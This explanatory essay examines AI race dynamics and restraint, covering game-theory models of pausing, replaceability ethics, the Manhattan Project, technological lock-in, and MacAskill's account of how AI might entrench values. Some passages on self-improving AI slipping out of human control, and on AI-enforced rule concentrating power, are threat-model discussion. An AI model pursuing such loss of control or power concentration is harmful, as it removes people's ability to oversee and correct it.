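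These pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its work for weeks without dropping out of the race. They came before Anthropic's delay, so they can't be evidence that rivals will follow it. In mid-September, TechRadar's opinion piece *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained that none of the executives calling for restraint had said which model would be delayed. Anthropic has since given an example, but a few days is too little time to tell whether its rivals will slow down or use the time to get ahead.

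### Unused computing power

A common argument against pausing is that factories keep making chips while developers wait. When training resumes, developers have more computing power and can use it all at once. AI researchers call this unused computing power an *overhang*. Capabilities might then jump, and people would have less time to react to each new model than if progress had been steady.

This matters more the longer the pause lasts. If available computing power doubles every nine months, as the amount that companies install each quarter does, a developer that keeps its share has about 11% more after six weeks and more than six times as much after two years. The argument is therefore weak against Anthropic's delay and much stronger against a long halt to training that does nothing about chips.

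Developers probably couldn't catch up completely after a pause, because some experiments can't start until others have finished. A government could also limit how fast training runs grow once the pause ends. Pacing avoids part of the problem because developers can keep using new chips, but more gradually.

But a pause could be worthwhile even if they did catch up completely. Suppose developers stop from January to June, then make a whole year's progress by December. Researchers get six extra months with January's models, but then models improve twice as fast for six months. That is a good trade if researchers can already see the important failures in January's models, but a bad one if those failures appear only in the more capable models built that autumn. On Amodei's account, a pause would have been a bad trade in 2023 but might be a good one now.

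Ideas, like chips, can accumulate during the six weeks. Anthropic's remaining researchers may use that time to improve their plans for the next model, which would make the model they start in January better than the one they would have started in November. Moving more than 100 people out of the teams that build models should offset some of this gain, since extra chips can't simply replace them, though AI increasingly can.

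### Lost leads and later benefits

Another objection is that a careful developer that slows down lets a less careful one take the lead. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic weakened this promise in February 2026, citing the problem of one developer pausing for safety while others carry on.

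The effect of a six-week delay depends heavily on the size of the lead. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. But China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind on Raschka's measure, and the same delay would use up almost half of that lead.

The loss may be smaller than these fractions suggest, because followers may also slow down if they have nothing new to copy from Anthropic for six weeks. The objection is also much weaker if all the leading American companies slow down together, because none would lose ground to the others. They would still lose ground to China, so Amodei wants to keep the chip restrictions and also seek an agreement with China.

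Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a six-week delay holds up cures for ageing and everything else, millions more people could die. If AI carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, the delay has to reduce that risk by about 1 in 1,450 to be worthwhile for people alive today.

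Six weeks of work on a leading company's security and alignment could plausibly achieve that, but nobody has measured it. The full harm from the delay also occurs only if the whole field is six weeks late. If OpenAI or Google releases an equally capable model in the meantime, patients lose very little, but safety researchers elsewhere gain very little time, and the main benefit is that Anthropic's own next model may be safer.

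## When every builder reasons the same way

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why two companies that would both rather slow down might fail to.

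If five builders all feel as Hassabis and Amodei do, each one sees the other four working, concludes that they will build the technology anyway, and carries on. Each is right about the other four, but only because the others believe the same about their rivals. If all five came to expect the others to hold back, none of them would build.

But if one of the five would build no matter what, the premise is true for the other four, and changing their beliefs won't help.

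### Two games

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, presents a simple model in which two builders, A and B, each decide whether to build or pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each scores 0. If only one builds, it wins unless its AI causes a catastrophe, which is equally bad for both. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. For illustration, let winning be worth 10, losing −10 and a catastrophe −90.

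If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, a lone builder's expected score is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. The other results follow in the same way. Each cell lists A's score first.

| Risk of 5% | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

A does better by building whether B pauses (5 instead of 0) or builds (−4.5 instead of −14). The same is true for B, so both build and end up with −4.5, although both would do better if they both paused. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A promise to pause is worth little unless somebody can enforce it, because each builder gains by breaking it.

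Now let the risk be 20% and leave everything else alone.

| Risk of 20% | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

If B pauses, A should now pause too, because even winning the race isn't worth the danger. If B builds, A should still build. This is an *assurance game*, also known as a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one where both pause and one where both build, and which one happens depends on what each expects the other to do.

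With W for the value of winning and D for the size of the loss in a catastrophe, the game changes from one to the other when the risk reaches

**W / (W + D)**

which is 10% in this example. The harm from losing to a rival doesn't appear in the formula. So fear of a Chinese victory, for example, can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, however strong it is.

The worse it is to lose, the more trust a pause requires. In the second table, A should pause if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to pause. If losing were worth −30 instead of −10, A would need to be 62% sure. And if the risk were only 11%, just past the point where the game changes, A would need to be 90% sure even with the original payoffs. Both could still pause at that level of risk, but a rumour that one of them was building could be enough to end the pause.

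A third possibility, which game theorists call deadlock, is that both builders would rather build together than pause together. Barnett and colleagues seem to see AI this way, since they expect its benefits to far exceed its costs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind for each round. Two players get 2 each per round if both always play unsafe and 1 each if both always play safe, but unsafe players may lose everything at the end. Over the whole race, playing safe is worth 59 to each, and playing unsafe is worth 68 multiplied by the chance of keeping it. Once the risk of losing it exceeds about 13%, both players do better overall by playing safe, even though playing unsafe together gives them more in each round.

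### Telling the games apart

Builders' beliefs about the danger are one kind of evidence about which game they are in. According to the LessWrong post, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. If they also think a catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good, then by their own estimates they are in an assurance game. But a commenter pointed out that the leader of an AI company may see winning as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever, which makes winning much more valuable. If winning is as good as a catastrophe is bad, the risk has to pass 50% before the race becomes an assurance game.

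Statements like those at Davos are weaker evidence than a builder's conduct, especially conduct that requires a sacrifice. A builder in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to think it would match a pause, because it gains if they stop first. A builder in an assurance game should be willing to let outsiders inspect its unreleased models, and should slow down when it gets good evidence that its rivals have. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would hide its work and treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. The conduct of OpenAI and Google during Anthropic's six-week delay will therefore be some evidence of which game they think they are in.

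The tables also treat B's choice as fixed while A decides. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that races as a precaution may create the rival it feared.

Real builders are rarely equal, either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one ahead of the other, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two are nearly level. If one is well ahead and fears a catastrophe, it may pause while the other sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing. Then each knows exactly what the other will do, and more trust between them wouldn't help.

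### Racing to the Precipice

A builder that stays in the race can still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

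A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each team then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If it cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the cost, ε/*n*, which happens at

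**s = μ / (en)**

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. A high μ means that skill matters more than taking risks, so teams can afford to be careful. The table gives the risk of disaster from the model's formulas when μ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
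| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. In the third row, adding a sixth team would raise the risk from 20% to 33% if no team knew any team's capabilities, including its own. The newcomer's presence makes all six teams less careful, even though it is no more reckless than the others. A company that enters a race to make it safer has to offset this effect before it does any good.

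In an exception, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. This happens when μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. In this case, only teams that know they are weak take chances, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind can't afford many precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity, so a lead of 0.2 with an enmity of 0.5 leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Teams that know nothing can't tell whether they are in a close race, and on average they take more care. (With low enmity and a low μ, full publicity can be safer than letting each team know only its own capability, but ignorance is still the safest.)

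This result depends on each team choosing its safety level only once, so no team can see a rival slow down and then do the same. It also depends on every team having to take part.

### When builders can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop both restrictions. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate that neither controls. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

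Suppose the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety research. Suppose also that a year of racing raises a firm's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and that safety research moves at half the speed of a race. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10% a year, compared with 5% if both keep level with safety research. The results depend on how the yearly risk compares with two thresholds.

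| Yearly risk of disaster | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects |
| Above 10% | Pacing |

When the yearly risk of disaster is between 5% and 10%, the firms are in something like an assurance game, and both earn more if both pace. Above 10%, a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Below 5%, both firms earn more by racing, so they aren't trapped. But they count only their own lost profits, so they would still race at a 4% yearly risk of a disaster that kills everyone, even though that would be terrible for the public.

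The biggest difference from the 2013 model is that information about rivals can make restraint easier. If each firm's new models stay hidden for a while before release, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can race in secret and have a lasting lead by the time its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR report on their unreleased models. In a one-off contest, a team that knows about its rival can work out how much safety it must give up to win, but over a longer period a firm can use the same knowledge to make its restraint conditional on the rival's. Today's AI companies are closer to the second situation, since they release models every few months and adjust their plans in response. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns, however, that racing encourages secrecy, which would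 remove the information that restraint depends on.

Openness doesn't always help, even when firms can respond. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each suspect the other might never stop. If they have very little trust, they race until disaster strikes. With somewhat more trust, they could agree to stop at the same moment, but if each can quickly detect whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to wait for proof before stopping. Faster detection can therefore undermine the agreement, until detection is fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

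Later work mostly agrees with the 2013 model about the effect of the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more firms increases both speed and the risk of doom. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off on average.

### Technologies that are not races

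All of these models assume that finishing first matters a great deal. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that it usually doesn't. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, and Karl Benz and Henry Ford from cars, but the balance of power between countries hardly changed, and every developed country now has electricity and cars. Computers developed through a long series of small improvements by people in many places, and chip manufacturing ended up centred in Taiwan.

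Nuclear weapons were an exception because a country either had them or didn't. When the United States built the atomic bomb, its enemies had only ordinary bombs, but when it built stealth bombers, they had planes that were slightly less stealthy. Alexander thinks AI is mostly like the stealth bomber, because a country two years behind still has AI, though worse AI.

He describes two conditions under which AI would be a race. One is that unsafe AI could destroy humanity and a careful developer has worked out how to make it safe. That developer should then build it before careless ones do, though he would prefer everyone to adopt the solution. The other is that AI improves itself so fast past some threshold that a six-month lead turns overnight into millennia of progress. But then nobody would have time to correct one version before the next arrived, and he expects that humans would lose control.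 He concludes that people can't dismiss safety by calling AI an ordinary technology and also insist on winning the race.

This is a good argument against holding both views at once, but AI could turn out to be something between a stealth bomber and an overnight explosion. A lead of a few months in hacking could matter in a war, as Alexander more or less accepts. He wrote before GPT-5 existed, and at the time he doubted that AI could speed up its own development much because computing power was so often the bottleneck. METR's finding that AI is probably already speeding up Anthropic's research makes his second condition more plausible.

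If he is right that winning is worth little, restraint becomes easier. In the LessWrong model, cutting the value of winning from 10 to 1 lowers the risk at which an assurance game begins from 10% to about 1%.

### A post that someone else would fill

Individuals use the same excuse as companies. A scientist might be asked to help build a terrible weapon, knowing that if she declines, someone equally good will start the next day.

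In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Glover (1975) treats "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of several arguments that a single act is too insignificant to matter. He thinks it is hard to refute if you judge acts by their consequences. He does answer a related argument about harm that is spread thinly. In his example, a hundred bandits each take one baked bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager would notice one missing bean, but together the bandits take everybody's lunch. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for a share of the hunger, however small.

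That doesn't settle the scientist's case, because the work she declines still gets done, whereas a bean that one bandit leaves alone stays on the plate. Glover can appeal only to side effects. He suggests, for example, that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". If her refusal influences nobody, its consequences give her little reason to refuse.

Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover, describes the worry that people would use such reasoning to rationalise terrible behaviour, so it might be better if few people knew about the reasoning. This worry is serious here because each scientist who accepts the excuse becomes available to replace one who refuses, which makes the excuse true for other scientists.

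In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered two people who shoot the same man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither person changed whether he died. Parfit's solution is that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm. This applies well to a weapons laboratory that could lose any one of its thousand scientists with no noticeable effect, since all thousand are doing the work. It applies less well to our scientist if we compare her only with her replacement, who hasn't done anything yet and won't do the work if she accepts the job.

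Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considers the chance that a single act triggers a larger effect. If a shop orders 25 more chickens each time it has sold 25, most customers have no effect, but one in 25 triggers a whole order, so each purchase leads to one extra chicken on average. The scientist can't be certain that someone would replace her. If there is a 5% chance that the post would stay empty for a year, refusing removes about 18 days of work from the project on average. By Kagan's reasoning, she has some reason to refuse unless her replacement is guaranteed.

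Julia Nefsky replied that Kagan hadn't shown that every such case contains a tipping point. She later argued that an act can help to bring about a result without making the difference, as long as the result might fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. By this test, the scientist's refusal can help to stop the weapon if the laboratory might one day run short of willing staff, but it is superfluous if the laboratory will always find enough applicants.

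In a 2014 paper, William MacAskill applied replaceability to career choice. He argued that a person deciding whether to take a job should judge the choice by her counterfactual impact, or what would change if she accepted. If another candidate would do identical work, she adds no harm by accepting. She might do some good by giving away her salary or by being more careful than the other candidate. MacAskill used this reasoning to defend morally controversial but lucrative careers for people who donate a lot. He and Benjamin Todd later advised against seriously harmful jobs in almost all cases, partly because their effects are so easy to misjudge.

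Some people would reject the whole exercise. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) notes that someone who cares about fairness may think unfairness is bad even when it burdens no one. If the scientist's colleagues have all agreed to refuse such work and she takes the post because one exception will make no difference, they can reasonably feel cheated.

### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) dates the height of this fear to mid-1942. That June, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German scientists were as capable and well informed as he was.

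He was right about what they knew. But at about the same time, the Germans decided not to give a bomb priority, because it would take an immense effort and they thought it extremely unlikely that anyone else would succeed. The Americans built one because they wrongly thought the Germans would, and their success proved the Germans wrong too.

The Americans learned this gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no serious progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while any real doubt remained. In February the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy", but by June he was speaking of the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the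 Allied armies into Europe, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't likely to have one soon, and by the spring of 1945 no doubt remained.

If the Americans had wanted the bomb only in case Germany built one, they should have slowed down as that possibility faded. Instead they carried on and used it against Japan, which had no bomb. This suggests that by 1944 the project's leaders weren't playing an assurance game, even if they had been in 1942. Groves's caution was reasonable at first, since a German bomb would have been catastrophic even if it was unlikely. But he never said how small the chance would have to be before he stopped, and Wellerstein observes that the possibility could justify nearly anything. Today's AI developers have better evidence that their rivals are real, because they can use their products. They could still say in advance what evidence of restraint by those rivals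 would lead them to slow down.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined to deter Hitler, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos when the German threat disappeared. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing Groves say in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He stayed for several more months because, as he explains in *Joseph Rotblat*, he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Once he learned that they had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

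Rotblat found that the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. In his account, the people who stayed did not mainly argue that someone else would build the bomb, and by then nobody else was close to building one.

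Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the biographer Andrew Brown's view that the British partly pushed Rotblat out. Groves was worried about foreign scientists taking secrets home, and it suited the head of the British mission to remove a man who was still a Polish citizen. After he left, Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's own atomic programme.

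The bomb was ready seven months after Rotblat left, and there is no sign that his absence delayed it. His work was about as replaceable as that of the scientist in the example. The side effects Glover describes might have mattered more, because many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason and could have asked why they were still there. But the chief of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, and he agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. He apparently didn't publish the real reason until 1985.

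## How early choices become hard to reverse

An early builder can affect the long-run direction of a technology only if its choices survive after later builders arrive, usually with more money and better methods. Some early choices have survived. Rails are 4 feet 8½ inches apart on over half of the world's railway routes because the English engineer George Stephenson had worked with that width on a tramway for coal carts near Newcastle. As the economist Puffert recounts in *Path Dependence*, Stephenson used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, and many of the earliest railways copied that line. The width has lasted even though most engineers have preferred wider tracks.

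### Why later builders keep an early design

The simplest reason is sunk investment. A company that has already paid for a machine will keep it as long as running it costs less than buying and running a better one. But this reason applies only until the machine wears out, and no railway still uses track or trains from Stephenson's time.

His width outlived the equipment because companies replace rails and carriages at different times, so each new piece has to fit the old ones. Neighbouring railways also benefit from using the same width, since their trains can then run on each other's lines. This is a *network effect*, which means a technology becomes more useful to each user as more people use it.

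Another source of path dependence is learning by doing. Builders get better at whatever they build most, so a design with an early lead tends to improve fastest, even if a neglected one could have ended up better.

People also train for a particular design and write rules around it. British railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons until after the Second World War. The economic historian Peter Scott, whose work Puffert summarises, estimates that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But the coal mines owned many of the old wagons, and rules that had made sense in the nineteenth century required a railway to carry them at set rates or pay heavy compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, which happened only after the government nationalised the mines and the railways.

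### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how these effects can let chance decide which technology wins. He set out the main argument in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published the best-known version of his model in 1989.

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Nobody owns either of them, so nobody can advertise or subsidise them. People choose between them one at a time and in random order, each when their old equipment wears out, and they keep what they choose. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

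In Puffert's numerical version, the first person who prefers A gets 10 from A and 8 from B. Every ten existing users add 1 to a technology's value. If A has *a* users and B has *b*, someone who prefers A gets

**10 + a/10 from A, or 8 + b/10 from B**

B is the better choice for this person once it leads by more than 20 users. If it leads by exactly 20, the two are equally good, and we can suppose that people then follow the majority. The same rule applies to people who prefer B, with A and B swapped.

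Until one technology leads by 20 adopters, each person who arrives picks their favourite, so the lead goes up or down by one as randomly as a coin toss. Once a technology is 20 ahead, even people who prefer the other adopt it, so its lead can only grow and the market is locked in.

A wins if its lead reaches 20 before it falls to −20. For a fair coin, the chance of this is the distance from the losing end divided by the whole distance between the ends:

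**chance that A wins = (20 + A's lead) / 40**

If the two start level, A has a 50% chance of winning. If A starts 10 users ahead, it has a 75% chance, and lock-in takes another 300 adopters on average. A head start helps less when network effects are weaker. If every ten users added only half as much value, lock-in would need a lead of 40, and the same 10-user head start would give A a 62.5% chance.

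Arthur points out that someone who knew everyone's preferences and payoffs could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. After lock-in, a small subsidy for the losing technology would achieve nothing, because the gap in value keeps growing. None of this applies to technologies that become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric dams, for example, get more expensive as builders use up the best sites. With such technologies, early luck averages out and they share the market.

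In the model, early luck matters much less if preferences are uneven. The table gives A's chance of winning for different shares of people who naturally prefer A.

| Share who prefer A | A starts 10 behind | A starts level | A starts 10 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 52% | 57% | 83% | 95% |
| 55% | 87% | 98% | Over 99% |

If 55% of people prefer technology A to technology B, A will usually win even if B starts 10 users ahead. A head start therefore decides the outcome only if the technologies are nearly equal in appeal or the head start is large. An AI company that pioneers a safer but less popular design would need a much bigger lead than if customers liked its design as much as the alternatives.

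### Keyboards, reactors and railway tracks

The most famous case is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, explains that Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its metal type bars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, but the machine sold badly, and there can't have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rivals were already building machines without type bars, and some had a more sensible keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

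Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because they could find people to use them. By then manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but retraining was expensive for typists, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

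David called QWERTY "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days. But the economists Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that Dvorak's keyboard is better in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies they cite put its advantage at 2–6% at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. Kay (2013) goes further in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, arguing that QWERTY was a highly efficient answer to its users' needs.

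So QWERTY is a poor example of a costly mistake, but early events may still have determined which of two decent keyboards became standard. Puffert thinks this depends largely on who taught typing in the early years. If manufacturers trained their customers' staff, a rival keyboard had a fair chance, but if independent schools did most of the teaching, QWERTY's early start with them could have been decisive. David showed that such schools taught QWERTY, and nobody has shown that manufacturers did much teaching.

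Nuclear power resembles AI more closely, because governments and a few large companies made the early choices. Most civilian reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this design became dominant because of temporary circumstances. Engineers had developed it for submarines, and during the Cold War governments cared more about the political value of demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear technology than about finding the most efficient reactor. Engineers then gained so much experience with light-water reactors that it made sense to keep building them. Cowan thinks other designs might have been better with the same amount of development.

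This is hard to check because the other designs never received the same development. Cowan later studied the problem in a model where nobody knows at first how good each technology is. Every trial of a technology improves it and reveals something about its quality. If buyers always pick whatever looks best today, they may never try the better technology often enough to learn that it is better. A planner who cared about later buyers would pay for more experiments.

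The third case is a lock-in that ended in two days. In 1885 most railways in the southern United States still had rails 5 feet apart, while nearly all the others used Stephenson's width. Where the two widths met, workers had to lift each carriage and swap its wheels. No southern railway in the interior could solve this by changing its width alone, because that would have cut it off from its neighbours.

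*Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how the railways changed their track gauge together. Many of them belonged to a price-fixing cartel, and in February 1886 its members committed to a date. On 31 May the trains stopped, and over the next 36 hours workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The work cost at least $1.2 million, or about $31 million in today's money. One railway spent roughly 1.6 times the mismatch's direct yearly cost to it, so it could expect to recover the money fairly quickly.

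Gross thinks the conversion might not have happened at that time or on that scale without either the cartel or mergers. The cartel gave the railways a place to agree on a plan, and its fixed prices let them keep the savings rather than pass them on to customers. The British coal wagons had too many owners for such an agreement, which probably helps explain why the wagons lasted so long.

The 1886 conversion is good evidence that a few large organisations can undo an early choice if they all gain from doing so. But the southern railways chose a track width that worked with the tracks most other American railways already had, rather than looking for the best one. Puffert finds that wherever railways have settled on a common width, it has been one of the earliest ones. Spain, which has its own width, would have to spend an estimated $5 billion to match the rest of Europe.

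### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis object that economists use "path dependence" for three different things. They illustrate all three with the contest between two types of home video recorder, VHS and Betamax, which VHS won.

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which VHS's win over Betamax can illustrate. If the two formats were equally good and chance picked VHS, the path dependence was first-degree, because history mattered but nobody lost anything. It was second-degree if Betamax turned out to be better but nobody could have known this in time. People may then regret the choice, but they did their best with the information they had. It was third-degree only if people could have known that Betamax was better and had a workable way to get it, but ended up with VHS anyway. Liebowitz and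 Margolis accept that the first two degrees are common, but they doubt that the third happens much, because somebody could make money by preventing it.

In another of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user, and its value rises by 1 with every ten users. Technology B is worth only 4 at first, but its value rises by 3 with every ten users. Each new user considers only the current values, so they all choose A. The first 100 users get a total of 1,450 from A, but would have got 1,750 if they had all chosen B.

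Now suppose somebody owns B and can foresee these numbers. The owner could make B as good as A for the first twenty users by paying the first ten 6 each and the next ten 3 each, at a total cost of 90. From the thirty-first user on, B is worth more than starting afresh with A. The owner could charge for the difference, up to 840 in total over the last seventy users, and so would make a profit by preventing the mistake.

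A company that is first can still lose its lead, as Sony did with video recorders. It launched Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling a VHS machine that could record for four hours, long enough for a football game. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Puffert cites evidence that network effects then helped VHS, because manufacturers and shops backed it when they saw others doing so.

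Puffert replies that in the interesting cases, usually nobody had the necessary foresight, especially with new and untested products. People can lock in a design before they know what the alternatives are worth. He adds that a competition may have large consequences for the winners and losers even if the total gain is the same. The coal wagons were extremely inefficient for decades even though many people knew it.

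Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether markets waste money. An early builder's choices could last even if markets don't, because under first-degree path dependence early choices persist without causing any inefficiency. Their remedy, the profit to be made from correcting a mistake, also works only if the person who corrects it can charge those who benefit. If a careless AI design makes a pandemic more likely, most of the people in danger are not customers of any AI company, so the owner of a safer design can't charge them for reducing the risk. Profit is therefore a weaker protection against dangerous designs than against inefficient ones.

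### Influence that lasts much longer

Stephenson's track width is only a little over two hundred years old, which is short compared with the futures that Beckstead and Ord consider. William MacAskill, in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), proposes three measures of how much a change matters over the long run. *Significance* is how much better or worse the world is, on average, for each year the change lasts. *Persistence* is how long it lasts. *Contingency* is the share of that time in which the world would have been different without the action that caused the change. The long-run value is the three multiplied together:

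**value = significance × persistence × contingency**

Suppose a company introduces a safety rule that makes the world better by 5 units a year for 40 years. If somebody else would have introduced the same rule 10 years later, its contingency is 10/40, or 25%, and the company has added 5 × 40 × 0.25 = 50 units. The width of railway tracks has high persistence. It probably has high contingency too, since Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool line proposed 5 feet 6 inches. But its significance is low, because trains run quite well on either his width or theirs.

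In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill discusses events that could have very long-lasting effects. He is not confident that any of them will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to be worth preparing for. He expects the variance in the value of the future, which measures how widely possible futures differ in value, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

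His argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He cites forecasts of a 77% chance that AGI would arrive by 2045. He thinks advanced AI would then more likely than not cause explosive technological progress, which would bring several ways to make a choice last.

**Institutions run by AI.** A government could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, put it in charge of military and police robots, and store copies in many places. As the AI learned, officials could reload the original to check that its successors still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. He considers it "reasonably likely" that a single power will dominate the world in the decades after AGI. If none does, he thinks countries could still,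 at least in principle, bind each other with treaties that AI enforces.

Death has always limited how long a ruler's values can last. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the army and the government with copies of himself. Medicine that stops ageing could also help a ruler's values last longer. MacAskill expects explosive progress to allow indefinite lifespans, which would also give rulers a selfish reason to hold on to power.

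MacAskill thinks that the vast majority of future beings will probably be AIs, whose makers can choose what the AIs want. A dictator could design citizens who were certain never to rebel, and so wouldn't need to spy on them. Even in a free society, people might give their successors today's moral views and so prevent them from finding better ones.

People will probably be able to alter their beliefs and preferences much more precisely than they can now. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and others might do something similar under social pressure.

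New technology has often disrupted existing power structures, but that will stop if people eventually discover everything there is to discover. MacAskill doesn't say when this might happen, but he expects the pace of change to slow before then. Better forecasting would also help rulers avoid mistakes.

**Concentrated power.** Competition between countries also causes change, but a single world power would have no foreign rivals. MacAskill thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, is fairly likely to concentrate power. He expects one country or alliance to become far stronger than the rest even if no small group takes over.

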